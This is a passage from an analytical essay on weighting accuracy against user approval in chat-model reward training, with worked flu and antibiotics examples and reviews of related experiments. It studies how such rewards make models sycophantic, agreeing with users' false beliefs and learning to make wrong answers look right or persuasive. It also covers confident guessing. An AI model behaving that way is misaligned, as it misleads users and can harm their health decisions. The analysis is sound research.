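By Pareto indifference, the overall value of a lottery can depend only on its average accuracy A and its average approval P, so it is a function f(A, P). If two lotteries are mixed half and half, the mixture's A and P lie halfway between those of the originals. Its overall value also lies halfway between theirs, because the overall ranking obeys the axioms. The same holds for any other proportions. The graph of such a function is a plane, so f is a weighted sum of A and P plus a constant.

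There is a good reason to doubt Pareto indifference here. Suppose policy X gives half its users a correct answer that they like and the other half a false answer that they dislike. Policy Y gives half its users a correct answer that they dislike and the other half a false answer that they like. If every score is 0 or 1, both policies average 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on approval, so any weighted sum ranks them equally. But Y is surely worse, because people tend to act on falsehoods that they like and ignore those that they don't.

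Multiplying the two scores for each answer captures the difference, since X then averages 0.5 and Y averages 0. The product rule is not irrational, because averages of the product obey all four axioms, but it violates Pareto indifference. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that accuracy and approval are not all that matters, and that the harm of a believed falsehood should have its own term. The theorem would then still support a weighted sum, but only for a developer who has a third signal to measure that harm.

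### Is an approval score a utility?

Harsanyi's theorem combines utilities, and the scores that developers collect may not be utilities. Pitis explains that the ranking comes first and the numbers only represent it. Rescaling a set of scores unevenly can keep individual answers in the same order but change the order of lotteries over them. Only one scale, up to the choice of zero and unit, ranks the lotteries correctly.

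For example, suppose one policy gives answers with Bradley-Terry approval scores of 4 half the time and 0 the other half, while another always gives an answer with a score of 1.5. The first policy has the higher average raw score, 2. But if the developer converts each score into the chance that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer that scores 0, the first policy averages 74% and the second 82%. Annotators compared single answers, never lotteries over answers, so their choices can't show which scale is right. Accuracy scores have the same problem. A score of 0.5 for the vague flu answer is a utility only if that answer is exactly as good as a coin toss between the truth and a falsehood.

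Pitis mentions another hidden assumption, that all the components use the same probabilities. The flu user gives the agreeing answer 0.9 because the user thinks antibiotics will probably work, but the fact-checker knows they won't. Combining the two scores directly mixes incompatible beliefs. Pitis suggests instead working out what each party would prefer given the best available probabilities. For approval, this would be the score a well-informed user would give.

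OpenAI's Model Spec similarly faults a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks models to consider how users might respond to relevant information, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It also warns models against treating a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made, because that risks paternalism. Informed approval is a plausible utility, but a thumbs-up doesn't measure it. To estimate it, a developer must first find out whether the answer is true.

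### Policies and conversations

Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and a ranking of every lottery over them. An agent that acts over many steps has infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories. Skalse and Abate prove a version of Harsanyi's result for this setting. If a ranking of policies depends only on their averages under several rewards, and some single reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces it too.

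Their proof describes each policy by a list of numbers, one for each pair of a situation and an action. Each number records how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for the corresponding action, so it is a linear function of the list. If the single reward's average depends only on the component averages, then moving the list in any direction that leaves the component averages unchanged also leaves the single reward's average unchanged. A linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the component functions. The harder step is to show that the lists produced by real policies fill enough of the space for the argument to cover every direction.

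The theorem also identifies the special cases in which a single reward reproduces strict priority or a constraint. When two rewards are combined, the single reward reproduces strict priority only if one of the two is constant across policies or they rank policies in the same or the opposite order. It reproduces "reach a minimum on accuracy, then maximise approval" only if the minimum is so low or so high that it makes no difference, or the two rewards rank policies identically. The theorem doesn't rule out multiplying each answer's accuracy and approval scores, because the product is already a single reward. However, as X and Y showed, the averages of accuracy and approval don't determine the average of that product.

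These results concern the ranking of all policies, and a single reward can often still rank the best policy first. On the flu question, strict priority and a weighted sum with w = 0.1 both put always giving the tactful correction first. But they order two other policies differently. One always gives the blunt correction, and the other gives the tactful correction 99.9% of the time and agrees falsely the other 0.1%. Strict priority ranks the blunt policy higher because its accuracy is perfect, while the weighted sum ranks the other higher, by about 0.96 to 0.93. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly. This seems right for chat models, because the KL penalty is meant to stop training short of the top-scoring policy.

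Long conversations require a fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking of histories matches a sum of step-by-step rewards, each depending only on the latest exchange, if and only if the ranking satisfies this axiom and the other four. Under this axiom, roughly, adding the same exchange to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor but may not reverse it. Corrections break this rule. After a false endorsement of antibiotics, retracting it is better than changing the subject, but after a sound answer, retracting it is worse. A judge that reads the whole conversation before scoring each message avoids this problem because its score depends on more than the latest exchange.

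Pitis shows that summing components can also lead an agent to a bad outcome when they discount the future at different rates. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of work is worth 0.3, discounted by 10% per day of delay, and a day of play is worth 0.5, discounted by 50% per day. When the two are summed, working every day is worth 3.00, playing every day is worth 1.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same choice each day, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the three plans.

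Pitis proves that when discount rates can differ in this way, no combined ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and stay consistent over time, unless the reward can depend on what the agent has already done. Approval usually arrives at once, while the benefit of sound advice may take days. By the same logic, a model that valued both over a long conversation might keep putting off an unwelcome correction until the next message. The problem disappears if both signals have the same discount rate, or if each answer gets one score and nothing later counts.

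### From the form of the sum to a weight

If all the premises hold, the theorem determines the form of the reward but not the weights. Pareto indifference even allows approval to have a zero or negative weight. Pitis uses this weak condition deliberately, to allow for components that the overall ranking should go against, such as a sociopath's preferences. A stronger condition, that the overall ranking must prefer whatever every component prefers, rules out only negative weights.

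To get an actual weight, the developer has to make at least one explicit trade. Continuity suggests a way of doing it. Start with the blunt correction for certain, and ask what chance x of false agreement would be acceptable in return for the tactful correction the rest of the time. Setting the two rewards equal gives

w = x / (0.3 + 1.3x)

A developer who would accept at most a 1% chance has a w of about 0.03, and one who would accept 10% has a w of about 0.23. The formula can also be used to check weights that look moderate, by working out the chance that a given w implies. A w of 0.5 implies that a 43% chance of endorsing useless antibiotics is acceptable in exchange for a kinder tone in the other cases. Few developers would defend that, but they would not see the problem from the ranking of the four answers, because the tactful correction still gets the highest reward when w is 0.5.

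The theorem also requires the same weights on every prompt. A developer who accepts a 10% risk of error about a film's release date but only a 1% risk about medicine seems to need two sets of weights. The solution consistent with the theorem is to include the stakes in the accuracy utility, so that an error about medicine lowers it more than an error about films. The developer must then judge how bad each kind of error is, since no checker provides that judgement.

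### Two signals as evidence about one quality

The next argument starts from the view that accuracy and approval are two measurements rather than two values. Suppose each answer has a hidden quality Q, and each score equals Q plus a random error. If the errors are independent, average out to zero and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and if nothing else is known about Q, the best estimate of Q is a weighted average in which the noisier signal counts for less:

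w = (variance of accuracy's error) / (variance of accuracy's error + variance of approval's error)

If the error in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error in approval has a standard deviation of 0.2, the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so w is 0.2. The estimated quality is then 0.92 for the tactful correction, 0.86 for the blunt one, 0.54 for the vague answer and 0.18 for the agreeing one.

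Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this argument yields a number from things a developer could measure. Experts could study a sample of answers closely enough to establish Q, and the spread of each signal around their verdicts would give its variance. The approach assumes that there is one quality to measure. If tact is a benefit in its own right, the formula would wrongly treat the approval score's reward for tact as noise and discount it.

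The assumption that the errors are independent is also strong, because a fluent falsehood may deceive both the fact-checking judge and the user. With the standard deviations above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the best weight on approval from 0.2 to zero, because approval then mostly repeats the judge's mistakes with more noise. A higher correlation makes the weight negative.

The most damaging failure comes from errors that don't average out to zero. Suppose users systematically overrate answers that agree with them. Collecting more ratings reduces approval's random error but not this bias. With 100 users rating each answer, the variance of the average rating falls from 0.04 to 0.0004, and the formula raises approval's weight, w, from 0.2 to 0.96. The estimated quality is now 0.87 for the agreeing answer and 0.62 for the tactful correction. The extra ratings have made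 the estimates worse because the formula treats consistent ratings as accurate.

A developer could correct for the bias if its size were known, but this requires knowing which answers agree with a false belief. A cruder fix is to treat the bias as an extra error that more ratings cannot reduce. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.6 on prompts where users hope for a particular answer, w falls to about 0.03 there. On prompts where users have nothing at stake, the extra error is small and w can stay high, so the evidence argument does not support using a single w for all of training.

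Large gaps between the two scores can also show that the formula's assumptions have failed. The agreeing answer's scores, 0 and 0.9, are four standard deviations apart under the original assumptions, which should happen to fewer than one answer in 10,000. If such gaps are common, at least one signal is wrong in a way that the error model leaves out, and the average of 0.18 means very little.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what to do when sources of reward information conflict. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system would infer a preference for toast from her words, but for cake from her behaviour. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Bayes' rule combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities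 of the observations under each hypothesis. When the two sources flatly conflict, every hypothesis makes one of them very improbable, and the result is likely to be meaningless.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose responding to two conflicting rewards by becoming less certain about the true one. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates agents that pursue each reward, mixes their behaviour in random proportions, and infers which reward would explain each mixture, producing a range of possible rewards. Measured by the true reward, optimising any reward in this range does at least as well as optimising the worse of the two inputs. In a small simulated kitchen where one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast, the ideal agent would make dough, which both dishes need, and then wait for more information. The new method and a variant of it were the least likely to let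 one reward overwhelm the other, although they sometimes did nothing. Adding the two rewards together failed most of the paper's tests for coping with misspecified rewards.

The kitchen is far simpler than a chat model's training, and the method needs rewards that are linear in known features. More fundamentally, uncertainty about the true reward changes behaviour only if someone can resolve it. If the agent can never learn more, maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the average of the possible rewards, which is again a weighted sum. This suggests that a developer could send prompts on which accuracy and approval conflict to a doctor or another expert before training on them, and that a model could ask the user a question, though neither step produces a value of w.

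### The weight as the price of a limit

In the remaining argument, the developer sets a limit on false answers and maximises approval within it, without having to decide what approval is worth. The weight is whatever value enforces the limit, like the 0.3 in the earlier flu example. A limit can be easier to defend than a weight, because a regulator or a pharmacist could discuss a standard such as "no more than 1% of answers on medicines may be false" but not a weight such as w = 0.16.

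The constraint argument makes the value judgement a more familiar one, which is an advantage, but someone still has to justify the 1%. A comparison with what people would otherwise rely on, such as a leaflet or a search engine, might supply a figure.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one from rational choice. Bowling and colleagues use a small decision problem to show that constraints on averages violate both independence and continuity, and the flu answers also illustrate the violation of independence. Suppose the rule is to maximize approval while keeping average accuracy at or above 0.8. The rule ranks always giving the blunt correction above always agreeing falsely, because false agreement breaks the limit. Now suppose each of these answers is given 20% of the time, with the tactful correction given the other 80%. Both mixed policies meet the limit, and the one with false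 agreement has higher approval, 0.66 against 0.54, so the ranking reverses. A developer therefore can't use the axioms to justify the weighted sum and a limit on the average to justify the weight, at least not if both are meant to describe the same ranking.

No workable penalty can enforce a limit of zero. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the approaches using an agent that seeks a short path to a target near a dangerous region. The agent cuts through part of the region under a penalty for danger or a limit above zero, but goes around it under strict priority or a limit of exactly zero. In training with a KL penalty, no weight achieves complete avoidance. Even at w = 0 and β = 5, the flu model agreed falsely 0.3% of the time.

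For limits above zero, the largest w that meets the limit depends on factors unrelated to the value of truth. Suppose the developer wants at most 1% false agreement on the flu question, and the base model gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time. The largest acceptable w is about 0.16 when β is 5 and about 0.70 when β is 50, because under strong optimisation pressure the model gives the tactful correction almost every time, even if its reward is only slightly higher. Changing the base model or the mix of prompts would change this value again. To justify a weight in this way, a developer would need to set the limit, reliably measure how often the trained model falsely agrees, and recalculate the weight for each training run.

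If 1% is the largest risk of false agreement that a developer would accept in return for tact, w is 0.03, as before. That developer should keep w at 0.03 and accept the resulting rate of false agreement, about 0.4% when β is 5. A developer who instead treats 1% as a limit on the rate of false agreement can raise w until the rate reaches 1%, but this gives approval more weight than the first developer thinks it deserves.

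## Practical arguments for a single reward

Most developers add their signals together because the standard algorithms take one number and the resulting models do well enough in tests. Few derive a reward from axioms. The practical argument for a single reward depends on experiments and doesn't require a theory of what accuracy and approval are worth. However, most of those experiments combined goals other than accuracy and approval.

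### The cost of keeping signals apart

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) treats training on several rewards as several maximisation problems, which generally have no shared solution. It calls the weighted sum of rewards the dominant practical workaround, but objects that sums are sensitive to each reward's scale and let conflicting signals interfere. The training system computes the sum for each sampled answer and passes the algorithm a single number, so the algorithm needs no changes. *SAW*, the paper on stage-aware weighting, calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. Its method adjusts the weights before the optimisation step, so it works with any variant of GRPO.

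Training on a sum of the signals also takes less compute than many methods for managing conflicts between them. Each update requires a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. A sum needs only one gradient per update, while those methods need one for each signal.

With two signals, there is only one weight to choose, so a developer can try five values in five runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that each weighting needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. With 15 signals, trying every combination of five values for the 14 free weights would take about six billion runs. Easy tuning is therefore a good argument for combining accuracy and approval, but not for combining a long list of criteria.

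### Qualities that no checker scores

Lambert asked two chat models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites readers to say which poem is better. That question has no right answer to check against, unlike a question about who is president. Developers first turned to human preferences for tasks like this.

Approval data is also plentiful. If an app has a million conversations a day and users rate one in 200, within five days it will have more ratings than HelpSteer2 has answers, each of which needed at least three paid annotators.

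Rewarding accuracy alone also causes problems. In the factuality experiments described earlier, it could make answers brief and uninformative. Apple's captions did much worse in preference comparisons without a reward for language. A reward for declining to answer can make a model evasive. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns 0.6, the model does best by declining whenever it is less than 60% sure.

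These failures show that accuracy needs to be combined with another signal, but the second signal in those experiments was another model's judgement of quality or clarity, not ratings from the people who had asked the questions. The case for including users' own approval is strongest where users are the best judges, as with the tone of a condolence letter.

### Keeping users

A company also needs people to keep using its model, and an accurate model can't help those who have left. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly but keeps only 80 of its 100 users, while a more likeable one answers 90% correctly and keeps 95. If each remaining user asks one question, the likeable model gives on average 85.5 correct answers and 9.5 wrong ones, while the other gives 76 correct and 4 wrong. Whether the likeable model is an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong answers do and on where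 the 15 extra users would otherwise have gone. If they would have read a more reliable source, such as the NHS page on flu, they might have been better off leaving.

The commercial argument doesn't justify an ever larger w. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first model than with the default, but they were no more satisfied with the sycophantic models than with the default. Avoiding a cold or lecturing manner may be enough to keep most users.

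### Sums and special optimisers

Some of the evidence that simple sums work well comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. By 2022, researchers had proposed many special optimisers to stop the tasks from interfering with one another. For example, MGDA looks for an update that improves every task at once, while PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's gradient.

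Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared special optimisers with an equally weighted sum in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. The tests included recognising 40 attributes of faces, interpreting street scenes and controlling a simulated robot. No special optimiser consistently beat the sum once the researchers added standard techniques against overfitting. The optimisers were also slower. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum on the faces, and with 50 robot tasks, three of the optimisers took more than a week, compared with 15 hours for the sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that special optimisers seemed to help partly because they also reduce overfitting. They don't rule out settings in which the sum does worse.

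Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%. Every special optimiser ended up on the same trade-off curve as this sweep. With French and Romanian, one setting of the weights did best on both languages, and none of the special optimisers found it. Calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Using the extra computing power for a larger model instead improved translation into both French and Chinese.

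These results transfer only partly to chat models. French and Chinese compete for capacity in a translation network, but a good French translation of a sentence never rules out a good Chinese one. Accuracy and approval, however, can conflict within a single answer, and a larger model doesn't remove that conflict because a user may still want to hear that a flawed plan is fine.

### Comparisons on language models

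Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, tested whether it helps to score criteria separately. A large language model judged answers on 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour, helpfulness and creativity. In one version, it gave each answer a single overall score from 1 to 5. In another, it scored each criterion, and the reward was the plain average. The researchers then evaluated the trained models on 16 benchmarks, with a different model as judge:

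| Training | Qwen3-0.6B, average | Llama3-8B, average | Qwen3-0.6B, TruthfulQA | Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 44.5 |
| One overall score | 39.3 | 57.6 | 29.5 | 46.2 |
| Average of 15 scores | 39.2 | 56.7 | 29.7 | 46.9 |
| Criteria added in stages | 44.8 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 48.5 |

Scoring the criteria separately and averaging them brought no overall gain. The staged method did better than both. It starts with the criterion that is hardest to improve, adds others once recent scores are steady or a time limit expires, and gives more weight to whichever criterion the answer scores worst on.

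However, much of the staged method's lead comes from two benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Without those two, the overall score is slightly ahead on the smaller model (40.7 to 40.3), and the staged method is ahead on the larger one (60.6 to 59.4). Tong and colleagues ran each method once and relied on automatic judges, so small differences mean little. Accuracy made up only a fifteenth of the averaged reward, and no criterion measured whether a real user liked the answer.

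In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) used separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. They compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model's answers with the best ones in the dataset and subtracted the share of losses from the share of wins. On truthfulness, the model scored 11.3 points before training, 11.9 after training on an equally weighted sum and 12.2 after training with their new gradient method. On overall quality, only the new method improved significantly on the starting model, by 2.3 points. The gaps may be small because training barely changed the model. The researchers strongly penalized departures from the base model because they had found weaker penalties unstable, and a badly chosen sum would do little damage when the model can change so little.

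Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found much more damage. They rewarded models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems, using nine methods of combining the signals. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while conciseness and clarity improved. With a plain weighted sum, accuracy on a 500-problem test peaked at about 51% and ended at 36%. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three, but accuracy still fell with the plain sum. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

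Lu and Jiang attribute the decline to the covariance between accuracy and the combined reward, which can turn negative partway through training because it depends on the answers the model currently gives. Their method, COVER, raises a signal's weight when a similar covariance falls too low. On the same test, COVER ended at 43.5%, better than the sum but about 10 points below its own peak. On an easier set of maths problems, where all three qualities improved together, COVER never beat the sum by much and finished as much as 2 points behind it.

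Other researchers object to sums because a high score can hide a failure. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes fixed weighted sums as a mainstream approach but cites the criticism that they can't distinguish general mediocrity from one serious weakness. *MINT* (2026) avoids weights by choosing training pairs according to the lowest score. These objections apply even when a sum takes little compute, because it can still produce a model that nobody should deploy.

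### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Their best example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward in the game of Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them together because winning required all of them. Silver and colleagues add that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals, and that human feedback such as a thumbs-up can express goals that are hard to define.

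This suggests that a chat model might not need a separate accuracy signal. If users approve only of answers that turn out to be right, the model has to learn what is true to earn their approval. The argument is plausible when users discover mistakes quickly, for instance by running the code they asked for, but it fails for the flu user, who rates the answer before finding out whether antibiotics worked. Go avoids this problem because the rules determine the winner, so a program can't earn the reward by merely appearing to win.

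Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to persuade people to help. A model rewarded for approval might likewise learn to persuade users that its answers are good. Their hypothesis is about which abilities emerge, and a model could know a lot of medicine without using it to correct anyone.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that one reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation. But they argue that real decisions involve several goals, and that a weighted sum can't represent strict priority of one goal over another or reach every good compromise. They also argue that separate rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is a list of length one. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, also considers learning from several criteria "really quite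 important" (IBM, *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*).

The practical objections that Vamplew and colleagues raise to a single reward matter most here. A system that learns from separate rewards can prepare for several trade-offs and switch between them when priorities change. After a failure, it can also show people which goal was sacrificed, whereas a system with one reward can show only that its action scored highest. Vamplew and colleagues add that the people responsible for the deployed system should see the available trade-offs and choose between them, because the engineers who choose the weights are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not bear that responsibility.

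Even their proposal eventually needs a rule for selecting one policy. The remaining disagreement is about when to combine the scores and who decides how. Training needs a single number for each update, but storing accuracy and approval separately requires almost no extra resources. A developer can therefore train on a sum and still keep the information needed to revise it. The single overall score in Tong and colleagues' experiment did as well on the benchmarks as the average of 15 scores, but it would not let a developer raise the weight on accuracy later.

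### What a successful trial justifies

A developer has good reason to use a sum of accuracy and approval if it does as well as the alternatives in trials under similar conditions, provided the trials would have revealed a loss of accuracy. Suppose 2% of the questions in a test contain a false belief, and the model's accuracy on those falls from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. With 500 questions and accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the developer could easily conclude that approval had risen with no loss of accuracy.

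A trial also tests a reward only at the optimisation pressure used. With w = 0.8 and equal starting probabilities, the flu model agrees falsely 27% of the time when β is 1, 36% when β is 5 and 84% when β is 50. A short trial at the lowest pressure would find almost no change from the original 25%. Similarly, Lu and Jiang's plain sum would have looked successful if they had stopped training at the peak.

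Which weight works best also depends on the target used for tuning. Xin and colleagues found that MGDA beat two rival optimisers when French counted for 90% of the final score, but lost to both when French and Chinese counted equally. HelpSteer2's weights were likewise tuned to predict a benchmark's labels. Lambert calls this general approach "empirical alignment", in which developers try to improve performance on specific skills without measuring how well the model reflects particular values.

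Different groups may also want different targets. *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues that a reward that doesn't distinguish between people is a poor choice where they are likely to disagree. A target based on average user satisfaction can hide such disagreements. It also leaves out people who never use the model but are affected by its advice, such as a patient whose relative asked the question.

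### Choosing the weight by asking users

Developers often compare models by asking users which they prefer. Meta tested several weights on users' reactions this way, and OpenAI relied partly on favourable user tests when it launched an update it soon withdrew. If the reward includes approval, this method is circular, because the developer is using approval to decide how much approval should count.

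The flu example shows the result. These are averages under the ideal policy with β = 5:

| w | Average approval | Average accuracy | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 61% |

Choosing w by a test that measures approval leads to w = 1, which ignores accuracy. Leaving aside the KL penalty, raising w can never lower the best policy's average approval. Suppose raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 did lower it. The new policy would need enough extra accuracy to make up for the lost approval, even though accuracy now counts for less. But then it would also have beaten the old policy at 0.5, so the old policy could not have been the best there.

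Real tests may favour a w below 1, because approval models make mistakes and users often like correct answers. Accuracy then counts only to the extent that users notice it. Where they can't tell a true answer from a false one, or prefer the false one, there is no reason in the test results to protect accuracy. Measuring how many users stay is less directly circular, but a user who stays because the model agrees with them still counts as a success.

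A developer who adds accuracy to the test must still decide how much it should count relative to approval. Suppose the developer ranks models by a score that is 70% accuracy and 30% approval. Without the KL penalty, no approval weight can do better than w = 0.3, because training and testing then use the same formula. In real training, where the effective weights differ from the stated ones, trial runs can help find the w that achieves this 70/30 balance, but they can't establish whether it is the right balance.

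## How the combined reward can make answers less truthful

A truthful model says what is true and doesn't claim more than the evidence supports. Training on a mix of accuracy and approval can make a model less truthful in three ways. The model may agree with users' false beliefs, guess when it should say that it doesn't know, or learn to make wrong answers look right. Most experiments on these problems used a reward with only one of the two signals, so researchers often have to infer the effect of a mixture from the effects of its parts.

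### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how training on a reward changes the frequency of any behaviour. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. In the ideal solution from the first section, training multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(βr) / Z. The behaviour's frequency after training is therefore the base model's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z, and Z is the base model's average of exp(βr). Subtracting the original frequency gives

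change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the base model's answers to one prompt. It is positive when answers with the behaviour tend to have higher values of exp(βr). For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the fraction of the base model's answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over those answers, and m₀ is its average over the rest.

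In the flu question, the behaviour is false agreement. Suppose again that the base model gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time. With w = 0.8 and β = 5, m₁ is 36.6, m₀ is 22.0 and Z is 25.7. The change is 0.25 × 0.75 × 14.6 / 25.7, or about 0.11, so false agreement rises from 25% to 36%.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition for an increase becomes simpler. False agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. This difference in averages is the reward tilt. For a weighted sum,

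reward tilt = w × (approval lead of agreeing answers) − (1 − w) × (accuracy lead of the others)

In the flu example, the agreeing answer scores 0.37 higher on approval than the average of the other three answers and 0.83 lower on accuracy. The tilt is therefore positive when w is above about 0.69, but the tactful correction has a higher reward than the agreeing answer until w reaches 0.77. Between those values, training can make false agreement more or less common, depending on β. At w = 0.73, for example, false agreement rises from 25% to 27% when β is 5 but falls to 7% when β is 50. Weak training favours the agreeing answer because the unpopular blunt correction lowers the average reward of the others. Strong training favours the tactful correction because it has the highest reward.

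The choice between those two answers follows a simpler rule. Their rewards are 0.9w and 1 − 0.4w, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing over tactfully correcting by exp(β(1.3w − 1)):

| w | Odds multiplied by, β = 5 | Odds multiplied by, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | about 4,900 |

Optimisation pressure therefore helps truthfulness when w is below the switching point and harms it when w is above.

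These numbers hold only if the fact-checking judge catches the error. If it misses the error and gives all four answers the same score, the tilt is positive for any w above zero.

Shapira and colleagues point out that if the base model is confident of the truth whatever the user believes, p is close to 0, so the factor p(1 − p) makes the amplification effectively disappear. This protection is weaker under strong optimisation. If the base model agrees with a user's false belief 1% of the time and gives each of the other three answers 33% of the time, training with w = 0.8 raises the rate of false agreement to only 1.7% when β is 5, but to 14% when β is 50.

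### From annotators' choices to reward tilt

The tilt in a learned approval score comes from how people compare mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other doesn't. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that people prefer the first. Shapira and colleagues average this difference over all mixed pairs and show that the reward tilt equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

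Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that whenever one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, people have a 60% chance of preferring the one that agrees. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so training on approval alone multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^β, or 7.6 when β is 5. A model that agreed 25% of the time before training would then agree 72% of the time.

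Shapira and colleagues also prove that agreement can win most comparisons without producing a positive tilt. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and each beats a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the crude answers' very low odds outweigh the plausible answers' small advantage. Very weak training would reduce false agreement, but at any β above about 0.1 the full formula predicts an increase, since training discards the crude answers and keeps the plausible ones.

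Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the tilt is still certain to be positive if the average log-odds exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. A steady 60% preference has log-odds of 0.41, well above that threshold.

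Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may prefer the agreeing answer because they find it more supportive or share the user's misconception. They also conjecture, but did not test, that rewards become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. The Chatbot Arena data described earlier fit this conjecture.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues audited three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a mistaken belief held by the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

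For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar across reward models and benchmarks, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

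The reward models therefore favoured correcting the user on most prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that people often reward truth. But on about a third, training would still push the model towards the user's mistake, and an average over all the prompts could hide this.

The audit has some weaknesses. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the tilt may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. At least one prompt is a question about the model's favourite colour, which involves no false belief. Companies often use larger reward models trained on private data, and these may do better or worse.

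A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers split the prompts into those with positive tilt and those with negative tilt, then applied best-of-N to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained on preferences. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on positive-tilt prompts and less often on negative-tilt prompts. This result is less surprising because the researchers used the same reward model to define the groups and select the answers. The prediction could still have failed, because they based the groups on another model's answers, written under special instructions, while best-of-N chose among ordinary answers.

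Best-of-N isolates the effect of the reward well because the language model stays the same and only the selection of answers changes. The reward here was an approval signal learned from annotators, with no separate accuracy score. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO also agreed with false beliefs more often than the original did. That comparison is closer to real practice, but it isolates the reward's effect less well because training changed the model's behavior on many kinds of prompts at once.

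The theory is also idealised. It treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to one question without affecting any other. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing learned on some questions may spread to others, and so may a habit of correcting. Strong optimisation can also find rare answers with mistakenly high scores. Finally, someone has to decide which answers count as agreement, and the vague flu answer shows how unclear that can be. (The same theory yields a penalty that would cancel the tilt.)

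### Confident guessing

Training can also make a model less truthful when the user has no false belief. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

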